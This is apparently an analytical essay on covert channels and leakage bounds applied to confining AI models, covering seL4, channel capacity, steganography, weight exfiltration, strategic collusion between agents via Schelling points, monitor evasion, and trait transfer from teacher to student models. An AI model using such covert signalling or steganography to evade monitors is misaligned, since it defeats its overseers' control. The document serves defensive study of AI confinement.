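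The processors of the time did not allow all of this. They had some internal state that no instruction could reset, and Ge and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to block signals through the memory bus, which all the processor's cores share. They therefore assumed that, when leaks matter, only one partition runs at a time. Hardware researchers later added a reset instruction to an open-source processor. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the instruction closed all the known channels of this kind on that processor and increased the chip's area by only 0.4%.

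Buckley and colleagues also proved that a system has time protection if it meets a precise list of hardware and operating system requirements. Their proof covers a single core and partitions that don't communicate, and they had not yet connected it to the existing proofs about seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, says on its *Time Protection* project page that complete time protection is not possible on present hardware. Sison (2026) still described the verification as ongoing in the announcement of a September 2026 talk.

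Even one permitted link between partitions can leak information in the wrong direction. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, considers a page of memory that one program may write and another may only read, so information should flow only from writer to reader. But when the reader fetches the page, it can displace some of the writer's data from the cache. The writer can detect the resulting delay in its own access and infer that the message has been read, so it receives an unintended acknowledgment. Sison's remedy is to clear only the affected part of the cache, which requires hardware support.

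The claim that nobody can close covert channels is too broad. Researchers have proved that storage channels are closed in seL4, a small kernel, and they have a plausible way to close timing channels if the hardware supports it. But these results only cover flows that the rules forbid. When the rules allow one partition to send data to another, the seL4 proof doesn't limit what the sender encodes in that data.

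### Masking a model's answers

A developer who wants to confine an untrusted model can use much of this work, for example by giving the model its own machines, as Proctor and Neumann would have done, and releasing its answers at fixed times. The answers would still depend on the model's weights, which are a hidden state. Hiding that dependence would require the developer to determine every token, which would leave no reason to ask the model.

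There are exceptions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a developer asks a model for the prime factors of a large number, in increasing order. The developer can check that each factor is prime and that their product is the original number. Since only one list passes, a model that answers correctly has no choice about what to write. It can still signal by refusing or by giving a wrong answer, but if the developer treats every failure alike, this conveys at most one bit per question.

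A model can still hide information in a correct answer if there are many correct answers to choose from. A proof-checking program can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid, but a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the model chooses which one to write. A choice among 1,024 acceptable answers can carry ten bits. Essays, advice and most computer programs leave far more freedom than that, and developers often want these kinds of answers as training data.

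*Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) applied Lampson's problem to AI. It defined AI confinement as keeping an AI from exchanging information with the outside without authorization, whether through legitimate or covert channels. Yampolskiy's proposal was close to masking. People would ask a confined AI only "safe questions", which they could also answer without its help, and would restrict the form of its replies. They could then check the replies, but they couldn't ask the questions for which they would most want a superior intelligence. Yampolskiy hoped only that his protocol might delay the harm.

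Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage limit how much a channel can carry, which is easier than closing it. For a model's answers, this means working out how many acceptable answers the model can choose from and how often it chooses.

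## Estimating a channel's capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, turns such counts of choices into limits on leakage. The most important quantity here is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Older security documents usually call it bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang objected to that word because engineers already used it for the range of frequencies in a signal, which is only one of the things capacity depends on.

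### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Let $X$ be the signal that a sender chooses, and $p(x)$ the probability that it chooses $x$. The entropy of $X$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

and measures, in bits, how uncertain a receiver is about the signal before it arrives. A signal that is certain has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin has one bit. If there are $N$ equally likely signals, the entropy is $\log_2 N$, which is the most that $N$ signals can have. Uneven probabilities lower the figure. If one of two signals comes nine times out of ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits.

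Noise may change the signal on its way, so that the receiver sees $Y$ instead of $X$. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after the receiver has seen $Y$. The mutual information is the uncertainty that $Y$ removed:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The sender can't do anything about the noise, but it can choose how often to use each signal. The capacity per use is the mutual information under the best such choice:

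$$C_u = \max I(X;Y)$$

Some signals take longer to send than others. If $E(T)$ is the average time per signal, the capacity per unit of time is

$$C_t = \max \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)}$$

where the sender has to maximise the ratio as a whole. Suppose a noiseless channel has a short signal of 1 millisecond and a long one of 9. Using both equally often gives one bit per signal, but a signal then takes 5 milliseconds on average, so the rate is 0.2 bits per millisecond. A sender that uses the short signal about 82% of the time gets only 0.67 bits per signal and still does better, at 0.28 bits per millisecond.

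### Noninterference and zero capacity

Noninterference is the property that deleting all of user X's inputs never changes what user Y sees. Testing for it shows whether any channel exists from X to Y, however small, but doesn't measure the channel's capacity. In 1987, Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* connected noninterference with Shannon's theory by treating a whole computer as a channel from X to Y. One use of the channel, which Millen called a trial, is the period that ends with an output to Y. The signal is the sequence of commands X gives during that period, and everyone else's commands act as noise.

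His theorem is that if X does not interfere with Y, the mutual information between them is zero, provided that X's commands are independent of every other user's. Under noninterference, Y's output depends only on the other users' commands. Those are independent of X's commands, so the output is too, and seeing it leaves Y as uncertain about X as before. This is true however X chooses its commands, so the capacity is zero. The independence condition is needed because another user might learn X's commands outside the machine and copy them. Y could then learn about X from the copied commands, even though X does not interfere with Y.

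The reverse does not hold, as Millen showed with a very small machine. Its state is a single bit, which Y can see, and each of three users has one command, which flips the bit. Deleting a command of X's changes what Y sees, so X interferes with Y. But suppose that the number of commands from the other users is as likely to be even as odd, and that Y has no way of finding out which. Then the bit is a fair coin whatever X does, and Y learns nothing. If the number is even with probability $q$, the capacity in bits per trial is

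$$C = 1 + q \log_2 q + (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

The capacity is zero for $q = 0.5$ and about half a bit for $q = 0.9$. It reaches a full bit when Y can predict the others' commands, for instance because an accomplice issues them. Noninterference in effect assumes an accomplice, which is why Millen called it pessimistic.

If noninterference has been proved, the capacity is zero and there is nothing to estimate. Finding interference doesn't show whether the capacity is large enough to matter. Bits per trial also don't convert directly into bits per second, because the rate depends on how often Y looks at the state. If Y looks too often, X has usually not had time to enter a command. If Y looks very rarely, each look may reveal a lot, but the rate per second falls towards zero.

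### Counting messages on Secure Xenix

Millen later worked out a method for estimating the capacity of noiseless channels using only a list of how long each signal takes. The National Computer Security Center demonstrated it on a channel in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, running on an IBM personal computer. The channel uses the inode table, which records the files in use. All programs share this table, and when it is full, an attempt to open another file fails.

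The sender arranges for the table to be full or to have one free place. The receiver then tries to open a file, and reads a failure as a 1 and a success as a 0. After a success it closes the file again, so that the place is free for the next bit. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing one takes 0.2. Each bit also requires the processor to switch between the two programs twice, at 3 milliseconds a time. That gives four cases:

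| Table before | Bit | What the programs do | Table after | Time in ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Receiver fails to open a file | Full | 18.0 |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens and closes one | Has room | 18.4 |
| Has room | 0 | Receiver opens and closes a file | Has room | 18.2 |
| Has room | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver fails to open one | Full | 30.0 |

The method counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Let $F(t)$ be the number of messages that take exactly $t$ milliseconds when the table starts full, and $R(t)$ the number when it starts with room. Every message begins with a 0 or a 1, and what follows is a shorter message from the state that this first bit leaves behind. So

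$$F(t) = F(t-18) + R(t-18.4)$$
$$R(t) = F(t-30) + R(t-18.2)$$

Over long periods both numbers grow exponentially, roughly as $a x^t$ and $b x^t$ with the same $x$. Putting these into the two equations gives $a(1 - x^{-18}) = b x^{-18.4}$ and $b(1 - x^{-18.2}) = a x^{-30}$. Multiplying them together removes $a$ and $b$:

$$(1 - x^{-18})(1 - x^{-18.2}) = x^{-48.4}$$

The largest solution is $x \approx 1.0336$. In $t$ milliseconds, a sender can choose among about $x^t$ messages, which lets it send about $t \log_2 x$ bits. The capacity is therefore $\log_2 x \approx 0.04763$ bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

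The National Computer Security Center also gives an informal formula, which assumes that a sender uses 0s and 1s equally often. Each of the four cases then occurs a quarter of the time, a bit takes 21.15 milliseconds on average, and the rate is 47.28 bits per second. The best code is faster because it runs into the slow case less often. When the table has room, it sends a 1 about 45% of the time instead of half. The gain is less than one percent, so the informal formula would have been accurate enough for this channel.

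The informal formula, which assumes equal use of 0s and 1s, does less well when their times are very different, as often happens after designers deliberately slow some operations. The National Computer Security Center applied both methods to a channel in which a program learns from an error message whether a directory is empty. Deleting a directory takes either 180 or 3,020 milliseconds, depending on the outcome. The printed results are 0.512 bits per second for Millen's method and 0.572 for the informal formula. At least one must be wrong, because a channel's capacity can't be lower than the rate of any code available to the sender, including one that uses 0s and 1s equally. With the times given for the informal calculation, Millen's equation yields more than 0.7 bits per second.

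Capacity is harder to calculate for channels that don't fit a simple table of this kind. *On the computation of covert channel capacity* (Asarin, 2010) gives methods for finding upper and lower limits on it, and shows that in some cases it can still be calculated exactly, for example as the largest root of a polynomial.

### Why estimates assume no noise

A real computer is busier than the one in this calculation. Other programs run in between the sender and receiver, delaying them both and changing the table. The National Computer Security Center cites an analysis in which such interference cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%. It nevertheless told analysts to leave noise and delay out of their estimates, because they depend on the machine and on how many people are using it. An attacker can also reduce the interference by waiting until few people are using the machine.

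The same reasoning applies to the other assumptions. The sender and receiver need time to synchronize, but they agree on the method privately and the analyst can't predict how efficient it will be, so the analyst assumes it takes no time. In Unix, between ten and forty operations can typically change or read a given shared variable, and the analyst has to use the fastest. Measurements of the time to switch between programs vary, so the analyst repeats them, perhaps a hundred thousand times, and takes the smallest value.

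This pessimism has a limit, because the estimate should count only operations that an attacker could really use. For example, a Unix command that changes a file's size runs faster when it enlarges the file. But a channel that uses the number of free disk blocks needs the slower operation, shrinking the file, because enlarging it doesn't change that number. An analyst who timed the wrong operation would overstate the capacity, and the designers might then slow the system down unnecessarily. If the estimate is too low, nobody deals with the leak. The figure had to be about right because officials compared it with thresholds in bits per second.

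Several channels together can carry more than any one of them. For channels used in parallel, the National Computer Security Center suggests adding their capacities and setting the switching time to zero, since the programs can send several bits before they switch. For the inode table alone, leaving out the switching time would raise the informal estimate from 47 to 66 bits per second. The US criteria of the time required an estimate for each channel but not for the total.

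A cautious estimate for a model pipeline assumes that the student extracts all the information the data can carry, because a limit based on how poorly one student extracts it may not hold for the next.

### A channel with zero capacity that leaks

Capacity describes what happens in the long run, and this can make it misleading even when someone has calculated it correctly. Moskowitz and Kang described a noiseless channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and the $n$th takes $2^{n-1}$. After $n$ bits, $2^n - 1$ ticks have passed, so the capacity is

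$$C_t = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

The channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. If a tick is a millisecond, twenty bits take about 17 minutes and forty take about 35 years, so whether the channel is a threat depends on the length of the secret. A second example carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

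They proposed to supplement capacity with what they called the small message criterion. It consists of three numbers that whoever is responsible for a system has to settle in advance:

- the length of the message in bits
- the time within which it would have to arrive
- the fidelity, meaning how much of it has to arrive correctly to do damage

A channel would be tolerable if it could not deliver a message of that length, in that time, with that fidelity. The criterion can be stricter for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang presented it as guidance to use with a capacity estimate and gave no general method for calculating whether a channel meets it.

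In *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (2016), Carrara and Adams distinguish two kinds of system. Security fails in a fixed-source system as soon as a channel has carried some small, fixed amount of information, and in a continuous-source system if information keeps flowing at a high enough rate. Carrara and Adams argue that Shannon's capacity is a poor measure of the risk, particularly for fixed-source systems, and propose another measure, steganographic capacity.

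The inode channel shows how much the distinction matters. At 47.63 bits per second, it would leak a 128-bit encryption key in less than three seconds. Leaking the weights of a large AI model, which may take up a terabyte, would take more than 5,000 years. The weights are also a fixed amount of information, but there is so much of it that only the rate matters.

### How much a text can carry

When a student model trains on a teacher's answers, the useful unit of capacity is bits per answer, or bits in the whole training set. It makes no difference whether the teacher wrote the answers in a day or a month.

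Suppose a developer would be equally happy with any of $N$ answers to a question. The teacher's choice among them carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, whatever code is used, because that is the maximum entropy of a choice among $N$ things. If an answer contains 20 places where the teacher could use either of two words, such as "begin" or "start", and every combination is acceptable, there are $2^{20}$ versions, or about a million, and the choice among them can carry 20 bits.

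The number of acceptable versions, $N$, is hard to determine. A simple count can be too high because choices may depend on one another. For example, a writer who says "begin" in the first sentence may have to keep using it. More often the count is too low. An analyst who lists 20 pairs of synonyms has not counted the commas, the order of the arguments or the choice of examples. The upper limit is 20 bits only if nothing else in the answer can vary.

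The capacity of other parts of a training set is easier to calculate. If the teacher may refuse any of 10,000 questions, its refusals can carry up to 10,000 bits. If a judging model decides the order of 10,000 answers, the order can carry up to about 118,000 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders. Shuffling the answers would remove all of this information.

### Hiding costs some of the capacity

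A sender that uses all its room may attract attention. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured this risk. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent one. In the standard story, Alice and Bob are in prison, and a warden, Eve, reads everything that Alice writes to Bob. Eve has to decide whether Alice is sending ordinary messages, which follow a probability distribution $P_C$, or messages with something hidden in them, which follow a distribution $P_S$. Cachin's measure of how well Eve can do is the relative entropy, or divergence:

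$$D(P_C \| P_S) = \sum_m P_C(m) \log_2 \frac{P_C(m)}{P_S(m)}$$

The relative entropy between the two distributions is zero only when they are identical, in which case reading the message doesn't help Eve guess whether it hides another. If the relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$ and Eve never falsely accuses Alice, she misses a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is more than 99%.

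If a writer uses "begin" nine times out of ten and "start" otherwise, a sender that encodes random bits in this choice will use each word half the time. Each choice then carries one bit and adds 0.53 bits of divergence. A standard result in statistics, which Cachin applies to repeated messages, implies that in the long run each choice multiplies Eve's smallest possible chance of overlooking the code by about 0.69. After a few dozen choices, the sender has little chance of staying hidden.

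To be safe, the sender has to keep to the usual nine-to-one ratio, so each choice carries at most 0.47 bits, the entropy of that distribution. The distribution's divergence from an even spread is 0.53 bits. The two figures add up to one because the entropy of any distribution over $N$ options and its divergence from an even spread sum to $\log_2 N$. A sender that ignores the usual frequencies adds exactly as much to the evidence against it as it gains in capacity.

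But this protection disappears when the usual frequencies are already even. Cachin imagines that Alice has a set of images that look the same, and that she always sends one at random, even when she has nothing to hide. She can then choose the image according to a hidden message, and no test will reveal the message. A model that is equally likely to write any of $N$ phrasings could carry the full $\log_2 N$ bits in the same way.

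Eve also needs to know what ordinary messages look like. Cachin points out that a string of random bits is a perfect cover in theory, although no warden would let prisoners exchange such strings. A language model's logits give exact probabilities for every token, but an untrusted model's logits describe what that model normally writes. If its training gave it a habit of favouring certain words, the habit is part of $P_C$, and comparing the model with itself shows no divergence. Eve would need a trustworthy model to compare it with.

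### A limit for the outputs of a model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies entropy to language models. It considers an attacker who controls the computer that runs a model and wants to smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. One of its theorems, which follows from Shannon's work, states that no scheme can reliably hide a message with more entropy than the outputs that carry it, apart from rounding up to a whole bit. Existing schemes for hiding messages in model-written text come close to this limit.

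They then reduced the room by checking the answers. A program that runs a model normally uses pseudorandom numbers to draw each token, and these come from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should arrive at the same token. It doesn't always do so, because tiny differences in rounding can tip the choice. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the checker accepts at position $t$, an answer that passes can carry at most

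$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits. In their experiments, only about 2% of positions were open in this sense. The limits for an answer of 500 tokens differ enormously, depending on what the sender may write:

| Tokens allowed at each position | Bits per token, at most | Bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 100,000 | 16.6 | 8,300 |
| Any of the 16 that the model scores highest | 4 | 2,000 |
| One, with a second allowed at 2% of positions | 0.02 on average | 10 |

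The last row is a simplification that Rinberg and colleagues use for some of their calculations. They warn that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions.

These ten bits measure only what someone could add by tampering with an honest model's output, not what the model itself expresses. If a teacher has an unwanted trait, the second computer runs the same teacher, arrives at the same words, and accepts them. A developer who is worried about the teacher itself has to count all the acceptable answers a different teacher might have given, which means using the larger, vaguer $N$ again.

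### Four bits for a trait

A trait can be a very short message. If a teacher's favourite animal is one of 16, naming it takes $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. Twenty free choices between two words can carry 20 bits, enough to name the animal five times, and so can twenty one-bit verdicts from a judging model. In Carrara and Adams's terms, this is a fixed source, so even a low rate of leakage can still convey the trait when the training set is large.

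Noise raises the number of answers needed, but not by much. A general result that Rinberg and colleagues use gives the smallest number of messages $n$ that can identify one of $K$ equally likely options, when each message has a capacity of $C$ bits and the receiver may be wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$n \geq \frac{\log_2 K - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)}{C}$$

Here $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. For 16 options and an error rate of 10%, the numerator is 3.14 bits. If each answer carries only a hundredth of a bit, the formula gives a minimum of 314 answers for the trait to get through.

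A student may well pick up less than the data can carry. But to rule out the trait by capacity alone at that error rate, a developer would have to keep the total capacity of a training set of 10,000 answers below 3.14 bits. That is about 0.0003 bits per answer, while a single free choice between two words can carry one bit.

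## Whether a small leak means small harm

A customer who limits a channel's capacity usually wants to limit the harm a leak can do. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion already accounted for short secrets that do damage even over a very slow channel. Schroeder de Witt argues more broadly that when the sender and receiver can reason about what to send, even a strict limit on information may leave the worst possible harm almost unchanged.

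### The strategic confinement argument

Suppose the service in Lampson's billing example calculates its bills with an old proprietary program that would cost too much to rewrite and that the owner cannot legally share. The customer can tell whether a bill is plausible but not whether it is exactly right, so she can only estimate how much information one bill can carry and multiply by the number of bills. If each bill carries at most six bits, a hundred bills can leak at most 600 bits.

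Now suppose that the service and its owner can both reason and know a lot about the world. The customer's data include her full financial record, and both programs know that lenders care most about whether a person will repay. Each can work out that the other would pick this fact, even if they have never communicated. Such an obvious common choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The bill then doesn't need to indicate which fact it is about, only the answer, yes or no, which takes one bit.

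Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. The limit of 600 bits is still correct, but the customer can't infer from it that the harm is small, because that assumes the sender won't spend its capacity on the most damaging fact. In his view the inference is sound if she can also establish at least one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
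- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

Ordinary capacity reduction often achieves the last of these when the harm is spread over many bits, as with the weights of a large model. Achieving it is much harder when the harm depends on a single fact, such as a diagnosis or membership in a protected group.

As worded, the condition on capacity is too weak. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit. A channel that flips 1.3% of the bits sent through it has a capacity of about 0.9 bits, which is below one bit and so meets the condition, yet a receiver who believes the signal will be right almost 99% of the time. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt asks that the channel carry almost no information about the fact, which is what the inference needs. Even the weaker condition is hard to meet when the fact is rare. A diagnosis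 that applies to one person in a thousand has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, so the channel's capacity would have to be below that.

The condition on strategy also needs care. Schroeder de Witt contrasts learnt agents with ordinary programs, which have no reason to prefer a credit score to a random fragment of the record, but the people who write those programs may have one. The programmer of Lampson's tax service, for example, could decide in advance that it would report the customer's income bracket. A model could choose what to leak after reading the data, without any prior arrangement with the receiver. This makes the problem more general, but leaks of damaging facts were already a danger in 1973.

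Schroeder de Witt accepts that shared knowledge is only a codebook and that classical capacity limits already allow for any code. His concern is that strategic agents choose what to compress according to the harm it will do.

### Would better monitors help?

More capable models should also make better monitors, able to interpret messages more accurately and find more hidden channels. Schroeder de Witt replies that monitors and agents don't benefit equally. Agents can obscure their messages to defeat a monitor that reads them. If the monitor reduces the channel's capacity, they can use what is left to send the most harmful fact. An overseer might also pose as a fellow conspirator to see whether an agent responds, but this stops working once agents can authenticate one another's messages.

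This reply is convincing for monitors that only read messages. Cryptographers have designed schemes for hiding messages that no monitor with realistic computing power can detect, given suitable assumptions about what sender and receiver share. But Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that none of these schemes has a principled guarantee against a monitor that deliberately alters the messages. Agents might get around such a monitor by resending whatever it corrupted, though experiments on their ability to communicate covertly are still at an early stage. His claim that capability favors the agents is therefore a prediction, and it depends on how much altering the messages hinders the people who want to use them.

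### Measuring a leak by what the receiver gains

Researchers in quantitative information flow have studied the difference between bits leaked and harm done since well before language models. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that one problem with Shannon's mutual information is that it measures an average number of bits. If a program reveals a random 20-bit password one time in ten and otherwise reveals nothing, it leaks only two bits on average, but it raises an attacker's chance of guessing the password from one in a million to about one in ten.

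Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure in 2009 that captures this. Let $X$ be the secret and $Y$ what the attacker sees. The attacker's best chance of guessing $X$ in one try is $V(X)$ beforehand and, on average, $V(X \mid Y)$ afterwards:

$$V(X) = \max_x p(x), \qquad V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \max_x p(x \mid y)$$

The min-entropy leakage is $\log_2$ of the second divided by the first. Its largest value over all probabilities that the secret could have is the channel's min-capacity:

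$$b = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x)$$

The password program has a min-capacity of about 16.7 bits, although its Shannon capacity is only two bits. Min-capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity, and the two are equal when the input fully determines the output. On a noisy channel, an analyst therefore can't bound an attacker's chances by substituting Shannon capacity for $b$.

Attackers do not always need the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage, which lets the analyst specify what an attacker wants. A gain function $g(w,x)$ gives the attacker's gain from making guess $w$, or taking action $w$, when the secret is $x$. The best expected gain before and after seeing $Y$ is

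$$V_g(X) = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w,x), \qquad V_g(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \max_w \sum_x p(x \mid y)\, g(w,x)$$

and the g-leakage is again $\log_2$ of the ratio. If the attacker gains 1 for guessing the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, this is the same as min-entropy leakage.

Alvim and colleagues proved a result that they call the miracle theorem. If a channel's min-capacity is $b$ bits, then

$$V_g(X \mid Y) \leq 2^b \, V_g(X)$$

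for every gain function with non-negative values and every probability distribution of the secret. The proof is short. Since $p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the gain after seeing $Y$ is a sum over $y$ of terms that contain $p(y \mid x)$. Replacing each $p(y \mid x)$ by its largest value over all $x$ can only increase the sum, as long as no gain is negative. What remains is $V_g(X)$ multiplied by the sum of those largest values, which is $2^b$.

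The theorem answers part of Schroeder de Witt's argument. He writes that models of quantitative information flow take the attacker's utility as given, whereas strategic agents choose which fact to send. But the theorem covers every gain function, including the one under which the agents' choice does the most harm. It also covers every code, because a signal with two possible values has a min-capacity of at most one bit, whatever rule the sender uses to choose between them. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) builds the freedom to choose which fact to send into its definition of maximal leakage, which is the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret.

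A leak can reveal a harmful fact that isn't in the data. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, so statistics about Lithuanian women reveal his height. They proved that a channel's capacity also limits how much it leaks about such secrets, however they relate to the data.

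### What one bit can do

Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers. An attacker who guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If one bit leaks, the attacker sees one of two signals and has a best guess for each. The attacker can be right only if the secret is one of those two guesses, so the chance is at most 2 in 1,000. The theorem gives the same limit, and in this case a small leak means small harm.

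The result is very different if a burglar wants to know whether a house is empty. Suppose the odds are even. Breaking in gains him 1 if the house is empty and costs him 10 if it isn't, while staying away gains nothing. Without information, breaking in has an expected value of

$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4.5$$

so he never does it. If an accomplice sends him one truthful bit, he breaks in only when the house is empty, and his expected gain is 0.5. No multiple of zero is 0.5, so the theorem's limit fails. It doesn't apply, because one of the gains is negative.

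The analyst can make the theorem apply by adding 10 to every gain, which doesn't change what the burglar should do. The leak then raises his expected gain from 10 to 10.5. The theorem guarantees only that this gain won't exceed 20, which is true but of little use for estimating the harm.

| One truthful bit about | Best expected gain before | After | Ratio | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.001 |
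| A yes-or-no fact, gain 1 for a correct guess | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The empty house | 0 | 0.5 | Undefined | 0.5 |
| The empty house, with 10 added to every gain | 10 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 0.5 |

The ratio can also hide the harm when no gain is negative. Alvim and colleagues describe a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, that reveals one user's password. The ratio is 1,024 whether the attacker needs all the passwords or any one of them. But an attacker who needs all of them goes from a chance of $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still hopeless, while an attacker who needs any one goes from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

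They therefore also studied additive leakage, the difference $V_g(X \mid Y) - V_g(X)$. It can handle negative gains, and adding a constant to every gain leaves it unchanged. To limit it, the analyst has to know the stakes. Let $S$ be the largest difference that the secret can make to the gain from any one action. For the burglar, $S$ is 11, because breaking in can gain him 1 or cost him 10. Their results imply that $n$ noiseless bits can raise the expected gain by at most

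$$S\,(1 - 2^{-n})$$

A one-bit channel allows half of $S$, and a ten-bit channel allows 99.9%. Cutting a channel from a million bits to one therefore only halves the worst case, which is the strongest support for Schroeder de Witt's conclusion.

Below one bit the limit does get smaller. If the whole exchange has a Shannon capacity of $C$ bits, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the expected gain can rise by at most

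$$S \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.59 \, S \sqrt{C}$$

A total capacity of 0.01 bits allows a rise of up to about 6% of $S$. To cut that rise by a factor of ten, the customer has to cut the capacity by a factor of a hundred. So a limit on information limits harm, even with strategic agents, provided the stakes are limited and the total capacity is far below one bit, though few useful channels are that narrow.

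These are worst cases, and a particular receiver may gain much less. Suppose noise flips one signal in ten. A burglar who is told that the house is empty then has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, so he stays at home. The channel still has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, but the signal is useless to him unless the accomplice repeats it.

### A trait that nobody sends

A teacher model can pass on an unwanted trait without any plan to do so. In that case the sender is not strategic, which meets the condition of Schroeder de Witt's rule, so limiting information should be enough to limit the harm.

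That would be too optimistic. He argues that there is no reason to expect a sender without a strategy to favor the most harmful facts. This is a good reason to worry less about a long record, since most random fragments of it would be harmless. But it offers little reassurance about a trait, because the harm depends on which trait the teacher has. The four bits that identify a favorite animal could also identify one of 16 ways of writing software, including one that leaves security holes.

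The strategy may also come from someone other than the teacher. An attacker who tampers with the teacher's training, or with the selection of its answers, can choose a damaging trait for the teacher to pass on, even though the teacher itself has no aims. To use the condition, a developer would have to rule out such a strategy for everyone who shaped the data.

One advantage for the developer is that a teacher without a strategy won't look for a channel the developer forgot to block. Kim and Choi's teachers did overuse new characters after a ban, but presumably because their preference affected many characters at once. The developer can expect a filter that works to keep working on the same teacher, whereas a strategic sender might adapt.

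Gain functions fit this case poorly because a student doesn't guess a secret and gains nothing from the trait. *Quantification of integrity* (2014) offers a closer measure, contamination, which is the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. But contamination doesn't measure harm either. If a trait makes one extra answer in a thousand harmful, a student that answers a million questions will give about 1,000 more harmful answers, even though one bit is enough to record whether its teacher had the trait.

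The square-root limit still applies, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose a teacher has a 50% chance of having the trait, and the whole training set carries 0.0001 bits of information about whether it does. If the trait can reach the student only through that training set, it can change the probability of any particular student behavior by at most about 1.2 percentage points. A developer could not show that the total is this small by counting the teacher's free choices.

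The alternative to counting bits is to measure a message's effect on the receiver. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) judge a suspicious message by how much it improves a model's performance on a chosen task. They compare this with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. A message can contain many bits and still be useless to a receiver, as a French text is to someone who reads only English.

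Since a student has no code, a developer would instead compare students trained on data from different teachers. Schroeder de Witt doubts that watching for effects will help with agents that are already running unless the effects become visible before the harm is done. Training usually leaves time to look for effects, because the developer can test a student before anyone uses it, though only for the behaviors the developer thinks to test.

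## What operating systems showed about narrowing channels

A limit on capacity is only useful if someone can impose it without ruining the system. Engineers who built secure operating systems in the 1980s and 1990s had to try to impose such limits, because the US Department of Defense graded these systems partly on their covert channels. They removed some channels, slowed others down and tried to log the use of the rest.

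### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Department of Defense published its criteria for secure computers in 1983 and adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in 1985. Engineers called them the Orange Book. The criteria ranked systems in divisions from D, the lowest, to A. From class B2 upwards, developers had to search for storage channels and determine their capacity, and from class B3 they had to look for timing channels as well. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gave them an idea of which rates to worry about:

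- More than 100 bits per second was high. Many terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally puts it out.
- Less than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most applications. Every system had slow channels that were part of its basic design, and narrowing them could cost a lot.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, administrators should, wherever possible, be able to audit a channel, which means finding its use in the system's logs.

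The inode channel in Secure Xenix, with its 47.63 bits per second, was therefore not "high", but it was far above the acceptable rate.

The thresholds were only advice, and in 1993 the National Computer Security Center conceded that the values of 1 and 0.1 bits per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". It recommended setting limits for each installation according to the data at risk. In one of its two examples, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each. Even a channel of 10,000 bits per second needs more than three minutes to leak one image, so in an hour a spy would get less than 0.2% of them and would probably be noticed. In the other example, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for an eight-hour session, so the limit should be about 0.002 bits per second to ensure that a key expires before all of it can leak.

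Millen made the same objection using a 512-bit key, which he thought was probably the most valuable information its owner had. At the rate the Orange Book considered acceptable, the key would leak in under nine minutes.

| Bits per second | 64-bit key | 512-bit key | One satellite image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 seconds | 5 seconds | 6 hours |
| 1 | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 24 days |
| 0.1 | 11 minutes | 85 minutes | 8 months |

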